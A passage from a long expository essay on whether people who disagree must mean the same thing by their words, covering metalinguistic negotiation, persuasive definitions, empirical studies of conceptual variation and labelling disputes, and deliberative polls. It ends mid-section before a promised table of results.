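The third step includes "almost certainly" because there are exceptions. Suppose one person says that John is not tall, meaning tall for a philosopher, and another says that he is tall, meaning tall for a basketball player. They use different standards, but they cannot both be right, because anyone who is tall for a basketball player is also tall for a philosopher.

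One can also argue in the opposite direction. The philosopher A. J. Ayer considered a theory on which calling thrift a virtue only reports that the speaker approves of it. If one man calls thrift a virtue and another calls it a vice, both reports may be true. Ayer accepted the paradoxical result that, strictly speaking, nobody ever disputes a question of value, rather than concluding that people must share a meaning.

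Both inferences would be convenient for a mediator. A mediator who was sure that two participants really disagreed could stop looking for differences in meaning, and one who found such a difference could tell the participants that they did not really disagree. But if the second step is false, a mediator can't safely rely on either inference.

### Meaning different things and still disagreeing

Plunkett and Sundell reject the second step. They begin with an example that doesn't involve values. One person says, "There is one proton in the nucleus of a helium atom." Another replies, "No, there are two." On a standard account of number words, the first has literally said that there is at least one proton and the second that there are at least two. Both statements are true. But the first speaker has also conveyed that there is exactly one, and the second disagrees with that false claim. People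 can therefore disagree through what they convey, even when what they literally say is compatible.

People may use a sentence to convey how a word is used. In an example from the linguist Chris Barker, a newcomer at a party asks what counts as tall in this country. The host points to a guest and says, "Feynman is tall." The newcomer can already see Feynman's height, so they learn only about the local use of "tall". If a second host said, "No, he isn't," the two hosts would disagree about how people there use the word, and they could find out by asking around.

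Plunkett and Sundell contrast this with a dispute between two cooks, Oscar and Callie, who have just tasted the same chili. Oscar calls it spicy, and Callie says it isn't. They agree about the taste, and they have no established local standard to discover. But in their kitchen, people stop adding spice to a dish once everyone calls it spicy, so each of them is promoting a standard. This makes their dispute a metalinguistic negotiation, a disagreement about how they should use a word, whereas the hosts in the Feynman dispute disagree about how people do use one.

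Such negotiations can also occur with words whose meaning seems fixed. The philosopher Peter Ludlow heard a debate on sports radio about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. Plunkett and Sundell suppose that, even when both speakers have all the facts, one consistently applies "athlete" to animals as well as people and the other never does. They take this as evidence, though not proof, that the speakers mean different things. If so, "Secretariat is an athlete" is true as one speaker uses the word and false as the other does. The speakers still disagree about which use is better, and this can matter to them because people give athletes esteem and sometimes money.

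The topic of a dispute can differ from the reason for having it. This is how Plunkett and Sundell answer the objection that the speakers are really arguing about whether horses deserve that kind of praise. When a couple argue about whether Subarus are good cars, their topic is Subarus, even if they are arguing because they have to choose a car. In the same way, the speakers on the radio can be arguing about the word "athlete" because they disagree about horses. Unless a mediator notices both the word and the motive, they may not understand why the speakers are arguing or why they care so much about the word.

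Another objection is that both speakers may use "athlete" to mean whatever it means in English, just as Guido used "billion", so they mean the same thing and one of them is mistaken. Plunkett and Sundell do not rule this out, but they argue that it cannot explain every case. In their example, a British speaker says "Burgers come with chips", meaning french fries, and an American denies it, meaning crisps. If they have simply misunderstood each other, their dispute is merely verbal. But suppose that they work for the same catering company, know about the difference and are writing a menu. They can sensibly use the same two sentences to argue about what to call the food, even though "chips" means different things in British and American English.

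The caterers have a practical reason to care which use of "chips" prevails, but people arguing over "torture" have a more serious one, because the label carries a legal prohibition and public blame. A moderator could introduce torture1 for the United Nations' definition and torture2 for the former US Justice Department one, and both sides might agree that waterboarding is torture1 and not torture2. This would help them see where they differ, but they would still have to decide which of the two the prohibition should cover.

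Plunkett and Sundell also explain why people may refuse to give up a word even when they understand the other side perfectly. At a rally or on the radio, many listeners already have strong feelings about words such as "freedom", "equality" and "torture", and a speaker who switches to a neutral paraphrase can no longer draw on those feelings. This matters less in a philosophy seminar, where people mainly want to understand the issue. A citizen who will not stop saying "torture" may therefore be making a reasonable tactical choice, and a mediator should not treat the refusal as a sign of confusion.

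When people negotiate over how to use a word, some answers are still better than others. If a biologist and a chef argue in a biology class about whether a tomato is a fruit, the biologist's use is better because it groups together things that belong together in nature, though the chef's may be better on a menu. Similarly, there can be good and bad reasons for defining "torture" a particular way in law, and people can be wrong about them.

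This analysis offers another way to understand Bob and Chris. Each may want "morally right" to express the concept that he thinks people should live by. Bob thinks people should be guided by overall welfare, and Chris thinks they should be guided by Kant's principle. But they seem to disagree even before they meet, when they have no shared language to negotiate over. Plunkett and Sundell answer that each already has a view about which concept should guide people's lives, and these views conflict even if neither man has heard of the other. They begin arguing about the words "morally right" only when they start talking.

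The analysis has more trouble with the most basic words. Describing the dispute about "torture" as a negotiation means saying that the parties disagree about how people *should* use the word. If the disputed word is "should" itself, the question becomes "How should we use 'should'?", which relies on the word in dispute. Plunkett and Sundell concede that in such cases there may be no coherent way to describe a real disagreement unless the speakers mean the same thing. The argument that disagreement requires shared meaning might then work for Hare's "good", taken in its most general sense, though not for "athlete", "torture" or perhaps even "morally good". But Plunkett and Sundell add that philosophers have not agreed on which moral words are basic.

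How people apply a word is better evidence of what they mean by it in some cases than in others. If two people agree on all the facts about Secretariat but differ over whether he was an "athlete", they probably use the word differently. A Kantian and a consequentialist who agree on all the facts may also differ over what is "right", but this may be because they share the concept and disagree about morality. Chalmers makes the same point about "conscious". Suppose one community says that only humans are conscious, and another says that flies are too. A charitable interpreter, who tries to read both sides as correct, would decide that they mean different things by the word. But if the concept is bedrock, they may mean the same thing, and one community may be badly wrong.

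### Persuasive definitions and essentially contested concepts

The idea that people fight over definitions because of a word's effects is older than the term "metalinguistic negotiation". In his 1938 paper "Persuasive Definitions", Charles Stevenson distinguished a word's descriptive meaning from its emotive meaning, the feelings it tends to express and arouse. A persuasive definition changes the descriptive meaning but leaves the emotive meaning largely intact, so people transfer their feelings to something new. In Stevenson's example, a community admires people who are "cultured", meaning well read and familiar with the arts. Someone who values imagination more than learning says that the true meaning of "culture" is imaginative sensitivity. Listeners who accept this definition will start to admire people for their imaginative sensitivity instead.

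Words such as "true" and "real" often signal that a definition expresses a value. A person who says that "real freedom" is freedom from poverty is probably not reporting how people use the word "freedom". But these words are only a clue, since someone could also say "real" when correcting a mistake about usage.

Plunkett and Sundell think Stevenson had an important insight, but they do not adopt his theory of what moral words mean. They also think people negotiate over many features of a word besides the description attached to its emotional charge. For example, Oscar and Callie agree about what "spicy" means in general and are only setting a threshold for their kitchen.

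In "Essentially Contested Concepts" (1956), the British philosopher W. B. Gallie argued that for some concepts, such as art, democracy and social justice, seemingly endless argument about their proper use is part of using them. People use such a concept to praise an achievement that has several parts, and they can reasonably rank the parts differently. One person may think the most important thing about democracy is that citizens can remove their government, another that everyone has an equal chance to hold office, and another that ordinary people take part in political life continuously. Each knows that others rank these things differently and defends their own ranking.

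Gallie saw that this could also describe people who are merely confused and use one name for several concepts. To exclude them, he required that the rival uses all derive from an original example whose authority every party accepts, such as a long tradition of popular struggles for political equality. It should also be plausible that competition between the uses helps to sustain or develop what the example achieved. A mediator could therefore ask whether the parties can point to something they all regard as a clear case. If they can't, they may have no common concept to contest.

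Stevenson's account gives a mediator reason to be suspicious in an argument about a word, because a definition may be a disguised attempt to redirect people's feelings. Gallie holds that such a dispute can be genuine, and that each side can support its use of the word with good arguments even though no argument will settle it. If Gallie is right, a group discussing democracy might do better to compare what each side emphasises than to vote on a definition.

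### Objections to the negotiation account

Plunkett and Sundell call metalinguistic negotiation "ubiquitous", but their main argument, that disagreement does not prove shared meaning, only requires negotiation to be a plausible explanation of many disputes. They do not claim that it is the correct explanation for any whole area of moral talk. Their examples and general theory of communication cannot establish how often such negotiations happen, and the philosopher Joanna Odrowąż-Sypniewska has argued that they are rarer than Plunkett and Sundell suggest.

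In *What Metalinguistic Negotiations Can't Do*, Marques (2017) argues that such negotiations are neither sufficient nor necessary for disputes about value. She is responding to Sundell, who extends the theory to words such as "beautiful" and "tasty" by treating them like "tall". On his view, these words are purely descriptive, and disputes about them seem evaluative because people are negotiating over the standard for applying them.

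To show that negotiation is not sufficient, Marques imagines a bad art critic who has long refused to praise an excellent painter's work. The painter seduces him, and he finally writes that her painting is beautiful. His new use of "beautiful" serves the interests of the people involved but has nothing to do with the painting's merits. If negotiating over a word requires only that people respond to their own goals, he could argue about how to use "beautiful" without arguing about beauty.

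To show that negotiation is not necessary, Marques describes two people who agree about all the formal features of a painting but disagree about whether it is beautiful. They may never have spoken to each other, and they may have no common project that requires them to use "beautiful" in the same way. She also cites experiments published by Liao and colleagues in 2016, which suggest that words like "beautiful" differ from "tall". People need to know the comparison before they can say whether something is tall, but they can call a statue beautiful without the immediate conversation supplying one. Marques suspects the same holds for other kinds of value, though her evidence here is about aesthetic words.

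The point about sufficiency seems right, and defenders of the theory largely accept its implications. *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2023) lists many reasons for arguing about how to use a word, such as coordinating on a joint project, winning an election, signaling group membership, intimidating somebody, or having fun debating whether a hot dog is a sandwich. It distinguishes these motives from the speakers' views about how to use the word. A seduced critic and an honest one could therefore promote the same use of "beautiful" for different reasons. A mediator who finds a negotiation cannot yet conclude that values are at stake and still has to ask why the parties care.

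Plunkett and Sundell disagree with Marques less than it seems about whether every dispute about values must be a negotiation over a word. They say that not every such dispute is one, and their answer about Bob and Chris allows for disagreement between people who have never met. But Marques would not accept that answer for the painting, since she thinks the two people disagree about its beauty and not about which concept to use. Her example shows that a mediator can find a value disagreement without finding any difference in how people use a word.

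The most practically important objection is that people who argue about torture usually think they are arguing about torture rather than about the word. Plunkett and Sundell (2021) acknowledge in *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Speaker Error* that speakers may strongly resist the idea that their debate is about language in any sense. If the theory implies that ordinary people are constantly mistaken about what they are discussing, that looks like a reason to doubt it.

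Their 2013 paper already contains part of a reply. Plunkett and Sundell say that ordinary speakers correctly recognize that they disagree, that the disagreement may be worth having, and that it ultimately concerns how to treat prisoners. Their theory adds a claim about how the words convey the disagreement, and people rarely have reliable intuitions about that. *Metalinguistic Negotiation and Matters of Language*, a reply to the philosopher Herman Cappelen, adds that speakers in a negotiation often care more about other issues, including ones unrelated to language, than about the meaning of the word. It would then be unsurprising if they denied that they were arguing about a word.

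This may be enough to defend the theory, but it helps a mediator less. If people can be negotiating over a word while sincerely denying it, their denial neither refutes nor supports the diagnosis. The mediator needs other evidence, such as how each person applies the word to cases where everyone agrees on the facts. Even a correct diagnosis can mislead people if they hear "You are arguing about the word 'torture'" as "You are *only* arguing about a word". The mediator would be more accurate to say that they define the word differently and also disagree about how a state may treat its prisoners, if both are true.

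### When people disagree about what kind of dispute it is

Sometimes the parties disagree about whether they are arguing about facts or words. In August 2019, *The New York Times Magazine* launched the 1619 Project, led by the journalist Nikole Hannah-Jones. Its name refers to the year a ship brought enslaved Africans to the English colony of Virginia, and its introduction proposed that Americans regard 1619 as their country's true founding.

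A reader can take this as a factual claim about when the United States began, and a critic can then reply that the colonies did not declare independence until 1776. A reader can also take it as a proposal to use "founding" for the event that did most to shape the country, which the date of the Declaration of Independence does not refute. Supporters and critics may agree about what happened in both years but disagree about how central slavery should be to the story Americans tell about themselves.

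The wider argument about the project was also partly factual. In December 2019, five historians wrote to the magazine to dispute, among other things, its claim that protecting slavery was one of the colonists' primary reasons for declaring independence. The magazine later changed the text to say this was true of some of the colonists. Historians can investigate that claim by studying what the colonists wrote and did, but such research can't decide what the word "founding" should mean.

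Each way of classifying the dispute favours somebody. Critics of the sentence about the founding can demand a correction if it is a factual claim, but have to explain what is wrong with the frame if it is a proposal about how to frame history. Plunkett and Sundell list several motives for negotiating over a word, including the wish to put forward a value judgement without taking responsibility for asserting it. Critics can avoid the argument about values too, by insisting that the only question is what happened in 1776. A mediator who announced that the dispute was "really" about the word "founding" would therefore take sides on a question that the participants contest. It would be safer to ask them, as separate questions, what happened, how much slavery shaped the country, and what they want people to call its founding.

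### Five verdicts

Someone diagnosing a dispute needs more choices than "verbal" and "real":

- Merely verbal: explaining the two uses of the word should end the dispute, as it would for the British and American speakers who simply misunderstand each other about chips.
- Factual: evidence about what happened or what would happen could settle it, at least in principle.
- Value: neither evidence nor definitions would end it. A moral bedrock dispute belongs here even when the parties have no simpler words for it.
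- Negotiation over a word: explaining the two uses would not end it, because the parties care which one prevails. They need to discuss what will follow from the label, as the caterers do when they write their menu.
- Mixed: more than one of the other verdicts applies. The argument about waterboarding is mixed if the parties are negotiating over "torture" and also disagree about what a state may do to its prisoners.

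## How much people differ in what they mean, and whether groups can sort it out

A mediator can't tell a merely verbal dispute from a conflict of values without knowing whether the parties mean different things by the disputed word. The philosophers' examples show that people can mean different things by the same word, but not how often they do. Psychologists have tried to measure this by asking people to compare and classify things, and computer scientists by comparing which words each political side uses together. Other researchers have given groups borderline cases to label and checked whether discussion led the members to agree.

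### Counting the meanings of "finch"

In *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts*, Marti, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried to count how many versions of a common concept exist in the population. They recruited 1,799 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay. Half judged animals and half judged American politicians. Each person got one target, such as a finch, and said which of two other animals, such as a whale or a penguin, was more like it. Everyone saw all 36 pairs of the nine other animals twice. For every answer, they also guessed how many people out of 100 would agree with them.

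The repeated questions were a check on how much of the variation was carelessness, and people gave the same answer both times in 88 per cent of cases. Average agreement between different people was 50 per cent, which Marti and colleagues take to mean that two people picked at random were as likely to disagree as to agree.

The 50 per cent figure is hard to interpret because each question had only two answers, so people tossing coins would also agree half the time. If a share *p* of the group chooses the first answer, the chance that two random members agree is *p*² + (1 − *p*)², which is never less than one half. A 70–30 split, for instance, gives 58 per cent. But the averages for individual concepts went as low as 33 per cent, so they can't be simple rates of agreement between pairs of people answering the same questions. A second analysis, which used each person's whole set of answers,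 gives stronger evidence.

In that analysis, a computer program sorted the people who had judged the same target into clusters with similar answers. It balanced how well the clusters predicted each person's answers against the number of clusters, favouring fewer. To allow for noise, it assumed that two answers from the same cluster would match 88 per cent of the time, as often as one person's repeated answers matched. Inconsistency alone would therefore not usually make someone count as having a different concept.

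With about 100 people per target, the program found between 5 and 13 clusters for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. A larger sample might contain more, so Marti and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. It relies on how many clusters contain only one or two people:

estimated total = clusters found + ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × *f*₁² / (2*f*₂)

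Here *n* is the number of people, *f*₁ the number of clusters with one member and *f*₂ the number with two. Suppose 100 people fall into 12 clusters, of which four have one member and two have two. The formula adds about four unseen clusters, for a total of about 16. Marti and colleagues used a refined version of the formula and report that even common nouns have at least ten to thirty variants of meaning.

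The number of variants is a poor guide to how often two people will differ, because nearly everybody might share one of them. The chance that two random people belonged to the same cluster ranged from 14 to 70 per cent across animals, but only from 13 to 33 per cent across politicians.

People were also poor judges of how many others shared their view. When actual agreement was anywhere from almost zero to about 80 per cent, they guessed on average that about two thirds of people would agree with them. Even those who gave very rare answers tended to think they were in the majority. They guessed higher when nearly everyone agreed, so they had some sense of which questions were easy.

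A second experiment tested whether the result depended on asking about similarity. Sixteen people listed adjectives for the same animals and politicians, and 1,000 others then said whether each of 105 adjectives applied to two of them. People were again consistent with themselves, giving the same answer 86 per cent of the time, and the program found 6 to 11 clusters for animals and 6 to 16 for politicians. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. They agreed that Donald Trump is rich and not humble, but disagreed about whether he is interesting.

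### Different associations and different meanings

These experiments show stable differences in how people think about finches and presidents, but it is less clear that they show differences in what the words mean. People's answers about whether a penguin is more like a chicken or a whale depend on whether they are thinking of its feathers or where it swims. Two people who answer differently would probably still agree on which birds at a zoo are penguins.

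The problem is clearer with politicians. People who disagree about whether Donald Trump is more like Richard Nixon or Ronald Reagan all know which man his name refers to. They have different opinions of him, and banning his name would not end an argument between them. Marti and colleagues acknowledge that people who disagreed about whether Trump is interesting may have understood "interesting" differently, and that their method cannot identify the source of the differences they found.

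They suggest that this variation may help explain why people talk past each other in political debates. That is plausible, but their participants answered alone. Differences in similarity ratings do not show that a difference in meaning caused any particular dispute, or that clarifying the meaning would end one.

### Borderline cases of justice and honesty

An earlier study by three of the same researchers, *Same Words, Same Context, Different Meanings* (Martí, Piantadosi and Kidd, 2019), used a test closer to moral argument. In it, 104 people read short descriptions and chose between a word and its opposite. Half judged political words, such as "justice", "fairness", "freedom" and "honesty", and the other half judged common words, such as "day" and "friend". The political questions included whether killing a murderer is justice or injustice, and whether making true but misleading statements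 is honest or dishonest.

The researchers dropped 11 people for unreliable or uniform answers. The rest answered a reworded version of the same question the same way 86 per cent of the time. A clustering program similar to the later one estimated about five versions of each word, with no more for political words than for everyday ones. People again overestimated how many others would agree with them. The researchers deliberately chose borderline cases, so their estimates are closer to the most people might differ than to how much they differ in ordinary conversation.

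The answers also mix several kinds of disagreement. One question was whether making murder illegal is freedom or prohibition. Nearly everybody wants murder to be illegal, so people who chose different answers probably differed only over the words. Another question was about the execution of a guilty man. Someone who calls this unjust may agree with an opponent that justice means giving people what they deserve but believe that nobody deserves to die, which is a disagreement about values. The phrase "a murderer is killed" leaves out who did the killing, so two readers may disagree because one imagines a court's sentence and the other an act of revenge.

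The program uses only the answer each person chose, so it would treat all these differences as differences in concepts. Researchers could help separate them by saying who killed the murderer, and by asking people whether the killing should have happened as well as whether it was just. Two people who agree about what happened and what should have happened, but still disagree about whether it was "justice", are much more likely to disagree about what the word means.

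This is evidence that people differ in what they take moral words to cover, but it does not show that these differences cause moral disputes. Testing that would require changing the definitions people use. For example, researchers could give some pairs of people a shared definition of "fairness" before they discussed a wage dispute, then check whether those pairs disagreed less than others about what to pay. If they used the word in the same way but still wanted different wages, differing definitions would not have been the main source of the conflict.

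### Unclear cases and different concepts

People may also classify a case differently because the case itself is unclear. In *Two paths to variation in semantic judgments*, Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2025) tried to separate this cause from differences in people's concepts, using cartoon faces with eight adjustable features, such as the curve of the mouth. In the first experiment, 253 people each adjusted one feature at a time and passed the face to someone else. Some tried to make it look as happy as possible, others as sad or as ambiguous as possible. In the second, 684 new people rated the emotions in 1,028 of the resulting faces.

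When people rated whether a face expressed positive or negative feelings, they agreed more about the clear cases than the unclear ones. The average distance between two people's ratings was about 0.7 for the happy and sad faces and 0.88 for the ambiguous ones. But when they rated how well the word "happy" fitted, their ratings varied more for the faces designed to look happy than for the ambiguous ones. They may all have agreed that these faces were happy and differed only over how happy, which is a weaker disagreement than one about whether the word applies. Still, the result suggests that giving people clearer examples will not remove every difference in how they use a word.

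Faces are also much more concrete than the subjects of most public debates. Liu and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Wang and Bi, which found that people differ particularly widely in how they represent abstract words such as "relationship". This suggests that differences over political ideas would be even larger.

*Exploring the Cognitive Diversity of Political Concepts* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that such differences matter much in politics. Altunyan and Edelman gave 476 Americans short questionnaires about their personality and moral outlook, then asked how important certain ideas were to freedom, justice and authority, such as how important free speech is to freedom. Grouping people by moral outlook produced two clusters, and adding the ratings of political concepts produced only one more. The researchers concluded that these ratings contributed little to political diversity beyond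 what people's moral outlook already showed.

The test was limited because the researchers chose the associated ideas from a list written by ChatGPT, and because someone who says that free speech is very important to freedom may be expressing a value rather than describing a concept. But the study makes it harder to defend the assumption that much of the difference between people's political views must come from what they mean by "freedom".

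### How political opponents use the same words

Some researchers infer what people mean from what they write and say, rather than asking them. They use *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that a program assigns to words based on the other words around them. Words that appear in similar contexts, such as "doctor" and "nurse", get similar numbers. A researcher can train one set of embeddings on each party's texts, line the two sets up, and look for the words whose numbers differ most.

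*Words are Malleable* (Azarbonyad, Arkut and colleagues, 2017) compares how parties used words in British House of Commons speeches. In its examples from 1983 to 1990, Conservatives mostly associated "democracy" with unity, while Labour members associated it with freedom and social justice. Conservative usage of "moral" moved towards religion, and Labour usage towards liberal ideas. Across the vocabulary, abstract words varied more than concrete ones.

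However, the words that appear near a term are only indirect evidence of its meaning. A Labour politician who often mentions democracy and social justice together may define "democracy" just as a Conservative does, but think that a democratic country should also share its wealth more equally. The program would find a difference whether the two politicians defined the word differently or only held different values.

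In *Evolving linguistic divergence on polarizing social media*, Karjus and Cuskley (2023) collected about 1.5 million posts that nearly 11,000 Americans wrote on Twitter (now X) in 2021. They sorted the users into left-leaning and right-leaning groups by which news outlets they did and didn't follow. Their program compared 3,582 words and emoji, and the common ones that differed most between the two groups included "woke", "lit" and several face emoji. They checked some of the program's results by hand.

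The two researchers then chose eight items that the program had rated as divergent and read 320 pairs of short passages containing them. They rated how similar the meaning was in each pair without relying on the program's scores. Some pairs came from opposite sides and some from the same side, so the researchers could tell why a word's meaning varied. If the left and right had developed different meanings for a word, its meaning would differ between the sides but not within them. If the word had several meanings that everyone knew, its meaning would also vary within each side.

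They found the second pattern. "Vet" more often meant a military veteran on the right and an animal doctor on the left, but people on both sides used both senses. The emoji had much the same function everywhere, although the program had rated them as divergent. For the eight items, the program's ranking was almost the reverse of the human one. Karjus and Cuskley concluded that such programs detect differences in topic and context as well as in meaning.

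A different mix of senses can still cause a misunderstanding, as it did with Bancroft and the bank, but a listener who knows both senses can usually clear it up by asking which one was meant. Eight items are too few to show how often political opponents misunderstand each other. Apart from "woke", none of the eight is a word that people commonly argue about in politics, so we can't learn from the check whether the two sides mean the same thing by "freedom" or "violence". The check does show that a high divergence score isn't enough to conclude that two sides mean different things by a word.

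### What discussion resolves

Companies that build AI systems often pay people to label examples, such as deciding which online comments are toxic. Labellers may disagree even when they see the same text, so researchers have used this work to study small disputes. When a question has a correct answer, discussion can make people much more accurate. In *Cicero* (2018), workers on a difficult word-association task argued over several turns about their answers, and their individual accuracy rose from 66.7 to 98.8 per cent.

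When a category is vague, it is harder to say what discussion should achieve. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, studied this with 316 workers and two tasks. In one task, workers decided whether Amazon product reviews were sarcastic, with no official definition of sarcasm. In the other, workers decided whether a sentence stated that a person had lived or died in a particular place, with a detailed definition on the screen.

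Workers first labelled ten texts alone. The researchers then put them in groups of three in which one member disagreed with the other two. The groups discussed each case by text in two rounds, and each member privately chose a final label or marked the case "irresolvable". The researchers counted a case as resolved only if everyone chose the same label. They kept 308 groups for their analysis, including 102 in which one member had dropped out, leaving two who disagreed.

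In fewer than 1 per cent of their predictions before the discussion, workers expected most people to disagree with their label. Yet opinion was roughly evenly split on most of the hardest sarcasm cases. This fits the overconfidence that Marti and colleagues found.

After the discussion, the workers gave one or more reasons why they had disagreed. In the sarcasm task, 43 per cent chose "fuzzy definition", meaning that other people might define sarcasm differently. In the task with an official definition, 28 per cent still chose it.

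Groups that blamed a fuzzy definition were less likely to resolve their case. In the researchers' statistical model, the odds of a resolution were about 77 per cent lower when everyone in the group gave that reason than when nobody did, with other factors held constant. Groups that called the case subjective, or said that the text contained contradictory evidence, were also less likely to resolve it.

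Definitional disputes can be easy to settle, as when James ended the argument about the squirrel in a few sentences. But Schaekermann and colleagues' workers had to choose one label, and nobody could tell them which sense of "sarcastic" to use. Explaining the two senses would have shown them why they disagreed but given them no reason to prefer one.

The result is also hard to interpret because workers explained the disagreement when they submitted their final labels. By then the discussion had failed, and some may have used the fuzzy definition as an excuse when it was not the cause. Having an official definition did not clearly help either. Some workers said that reading it had settled their case, but the model showed no significant difference between the two tasks after controlling for the other factors.

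About half of the groups that began split two to one ended with everyone accepting the majority's label. The rest either moved to the minority's label or stayed divided. The researchers gave the workers some incentive to agree by offering them an extra 50 cents whenever the whole group reached the experts' answer.

On the 25 sentences with known answers, workers who had talked with each other were more accurate than those who only reconsidered their answers or those who saw that others disagreed but could not talk to them. The two conditions without discussion had only about 25 people each, but the result suggests that showing people a disagreement may do little unless they can also exchange reasons.

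### Separate remedies for unclear cases and disagreement

Chen and Zhang (2023), in *Judgment Sieve*, tested whether groups could do better by identifying what kind of uncertainty they had before trying to reduce it. In one task, workers rated how similar two words were, and in the other, they rated how toxic a comment on Wikipedia's discussion pages was. Each worker marked the range of scores that seemed acceptable instead of giving a single score.

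These ranges provided two measurements. *Ambiguity* was the average width of the ranges, since a worker who is unsure about a comment will accept more scores, such as anything from 0.1 to 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. *Disagreement* was high when the ranges overlapped less than expected by chance. If one worker marks 0.1 to 0.2 and another marks 0.8 to 0.9, both are confident and they disagree.

The researchers addressed ambiguous cases by giving workers more context, either a sentence using each of the two words or the comment to which the Wikipedia user was replying. For cases with high disagreement, separate workers deliberated in groups of two or three and wrote guidelines to prevent similar disagreements. The researchers added these guidelines to the instructions for new workers.

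Among the most ambiguous tenth of items, context reduced ambiguity by 21.4 per cent for the word pairs and 25.7 per cent for the comments. Among the tenth with the most disagreement, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2 per cent for the word pairs and 11.2 per cent for the comments. Each task had only 50 items, so each of these figures comes from five items. Extreme scores also tend to become less extreme when measured again, but this probably isn't the whole explanation, because the wrong remedy did not produce a significant reduction on the same items.

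Adding guidelines to every item had no statistically significant effect on either kind of uncertainty. Adding context to every item reduced ambiguity, while average disagreement rose slightly but not significantly. When Chen and Zhang simulated giving each of the most uncertain items the remedy it needed, both kinds of uncertainty fell on average across the full set, but not significantly.

The new guidelines also made workers less certain about the most disputed word pairs. Under one guideline, opposites such as "good" and "evil" counted as similar. Chen and Zhang suspect that the guidelines led people to consider possibilities they had previously ignored. A mediator might see the same effect when two people who were each sure what "harm" meant learn that it has several reasonable definitions. They would disagree less but also be less sure of their own answers.

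The measure of disagreement does not separate definitional disputes from value disagreements. Two workers may give a comment different toxicity scores because they define "toxic" differently or because they disagree about how people should treat each other online. One of the guidelines was "Statements about policies not people are not considered toxic." New workers who followed it would give more similar scores. But a worker who thinks proposing a cruel policy is as bad as insulting a person would still think so, and would only have stopped expressing that view in their ratings.

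### Leaving the boundary open

A group can also record its different interpretations without choosing between them. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) starts from the problem that people who request labels often can't write complete guidelines in advance, even for simple concepts. Workers then interpret the category differently, and the usual quality checks may reject honest work as careless.

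The Revolt system uses workers' disagreements to find the unclear parts of a category, then organises the items so that the person who ordered the labels can decide about them later. For example, if a company asks for pictures of cats and workers disagree about whether to include cartoons, Revolt can group the cartoon cats so that the company can include or exclude them. In experiments, it produced high-quality labels without guidelines. It cost more than ordinary labelling at first, but the same groups could serve several definitions without relabelling. A version in which workers collaborated was more accurate and cheaper than one in which they did not.

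This resembles Chalmers's subscript gambit, and it works well for a company that can choose whichever definition suits its product and change that definition next year. Citizens discussing a law against "exploiting" tenants could use it to list the disputed kinds of conduct, such as raising the rent on someone who can't afford to move. But the same law will apply to all the citizens, so they would still have to agree which kinds of conduct to forbid.

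## What deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies measure

Deliberative polls survey the same people before and after they discuss a policy. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab counts more than 150 of these polls in over 50 countries and jurisdictions. The surveys record what people think about the policy but not how they interpret the words in the questions, so they don't measure whether discussion brings people closer on what a word like "exploitation" means. This matters because people who must live under one law can't each keep their own definition.

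### From the first survey to the second

A deliberative poll has five main steps, and a shared definition could enter at any of them:

1. Organisers survey a random sample of the public. If the questionnaire defines a disputed word, everyone starts from the same definition. Otherwise people supply their own.
2. They send out the briefing materials, which can define a word or point out that the two sides use it differently.
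3. At the weekend event, they assign participants at random to small groups. A moderator can ask what somebody means by a word, though organisers train moderators to intervene as little and as neutrally as possible.
4. The groups draw up questions for a panel of competing experts and policy makers. A group can ask the panel for a definition, and the panellists may offer rival ones.
5. Participants answer the original questions again.

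Participants receive the briefing materials after the first survey. If a definition appears only in those materials, participants may interpret the same question differently in the second survey. For a fair comparison, organisers would have to choose one definition and print it in both questionnaires. That choice is awkward with a word like "torture", where each side's definition favours its own conclusion.

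Some published results show the difficulty. In a 2010 poll in the United Kingdom, the share of participants who wanted political parties to practise more "internal democracy" fell from 69 to 61 per cent. Some may have changed their minds about how much say party members should have, while others may have changed their understanding of the term. A steady figure is no easier to interpret. In Porto Alegre, Brazil, the share of participants who thought civil servants' pay rises should depend on "productivity" was 69 per cent before deliberation and 71 per cent afterwards. Participants could have first taken productivity to mean how many forms an official processes, and later how well the official serves the public. The figures neither suggest that this happened nor rule it out.

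Citizens' assemblies take longer than deliberative polls and end in recommendations instead of questionnaires. In *When is a citizens' assembly not a citizens' assembly?*, Hughes describes randomly selected members who meet over several days, hear evidence and question witnesses before reaching their recommendations. People who have to write a recommendation together have more reason to ask what its words cover than people who fill in a questionnaire alone. Unlike poll participants, they can also settle on a vague phrase that each of them reads differently.

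Political scientists have looked for effects of discussion besides changes in the percentage of people who hold each opinion. Three of their ideas are closely related to whether people understand each other.

### Lining up the options

People who disagree about which option is best may still agree on how to order the options along a line. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013), which analyses polls from the 1990s and early 2000s, gives the example of choosing between coal, natural gas and wind. Coal is the cheapest and dirtiest, wind is the cleanest and most expensive, and gas is in between on both. Somebody who cares most about the environment will rank wind first, then gas, then coal. Somebody who cares most about cost will rank them the other way round, and a person in the middle will put gas first. All these rankings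 are *single-peaked* along the line from coal to wind, because each person likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Only rankings that put gas last are not single-peaked.

This matters because majority votes can go round in a circle. Suppose a third of a group prefers coal to gas and gas to wind, another third prefers gas to wind and wind to coal, and the rest prefer wind to coal and coal to gas. Majorities then prefer coal to gas, gas to wind, and wind to coal. This can't happen if everyone's ranking fits one line. In that case, with an odd number of voters, the favourite of the person in the middle of the line beats every other option in a head-to-head vote.

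Real groups seldom fit a line perfectly, so List and colleagues measure how close they come:

*S* = *m* / *n*

Here *n* is the number of people in the group and *m* is the largest number whose rankings all fit a single ordering of the options. Take ten people:

- Four rank coal first, then gas, then wind.
- Three rank wind first, then gas, then coal.
- One ranks gas first, then wind, then coal.
- Two rank wind first, then coal, then gas.

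With gas in the middle of the line, everyone fits except the two who put it last. With coal or wind in the middle, only six people fit. So *m* is 8 and the score is 0.8. With three options and no ties, the score can't fall below two thirds, because the option that the fewest people rank last can always go in the middle. The minimum is one third with four options and two fifteenths with five, so comparing raw scores from questions with different numbers of options is misleading.

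List and colleagues calculated the score for thirteen issues in nine deliberative polls. Six of the issues show the range of results:

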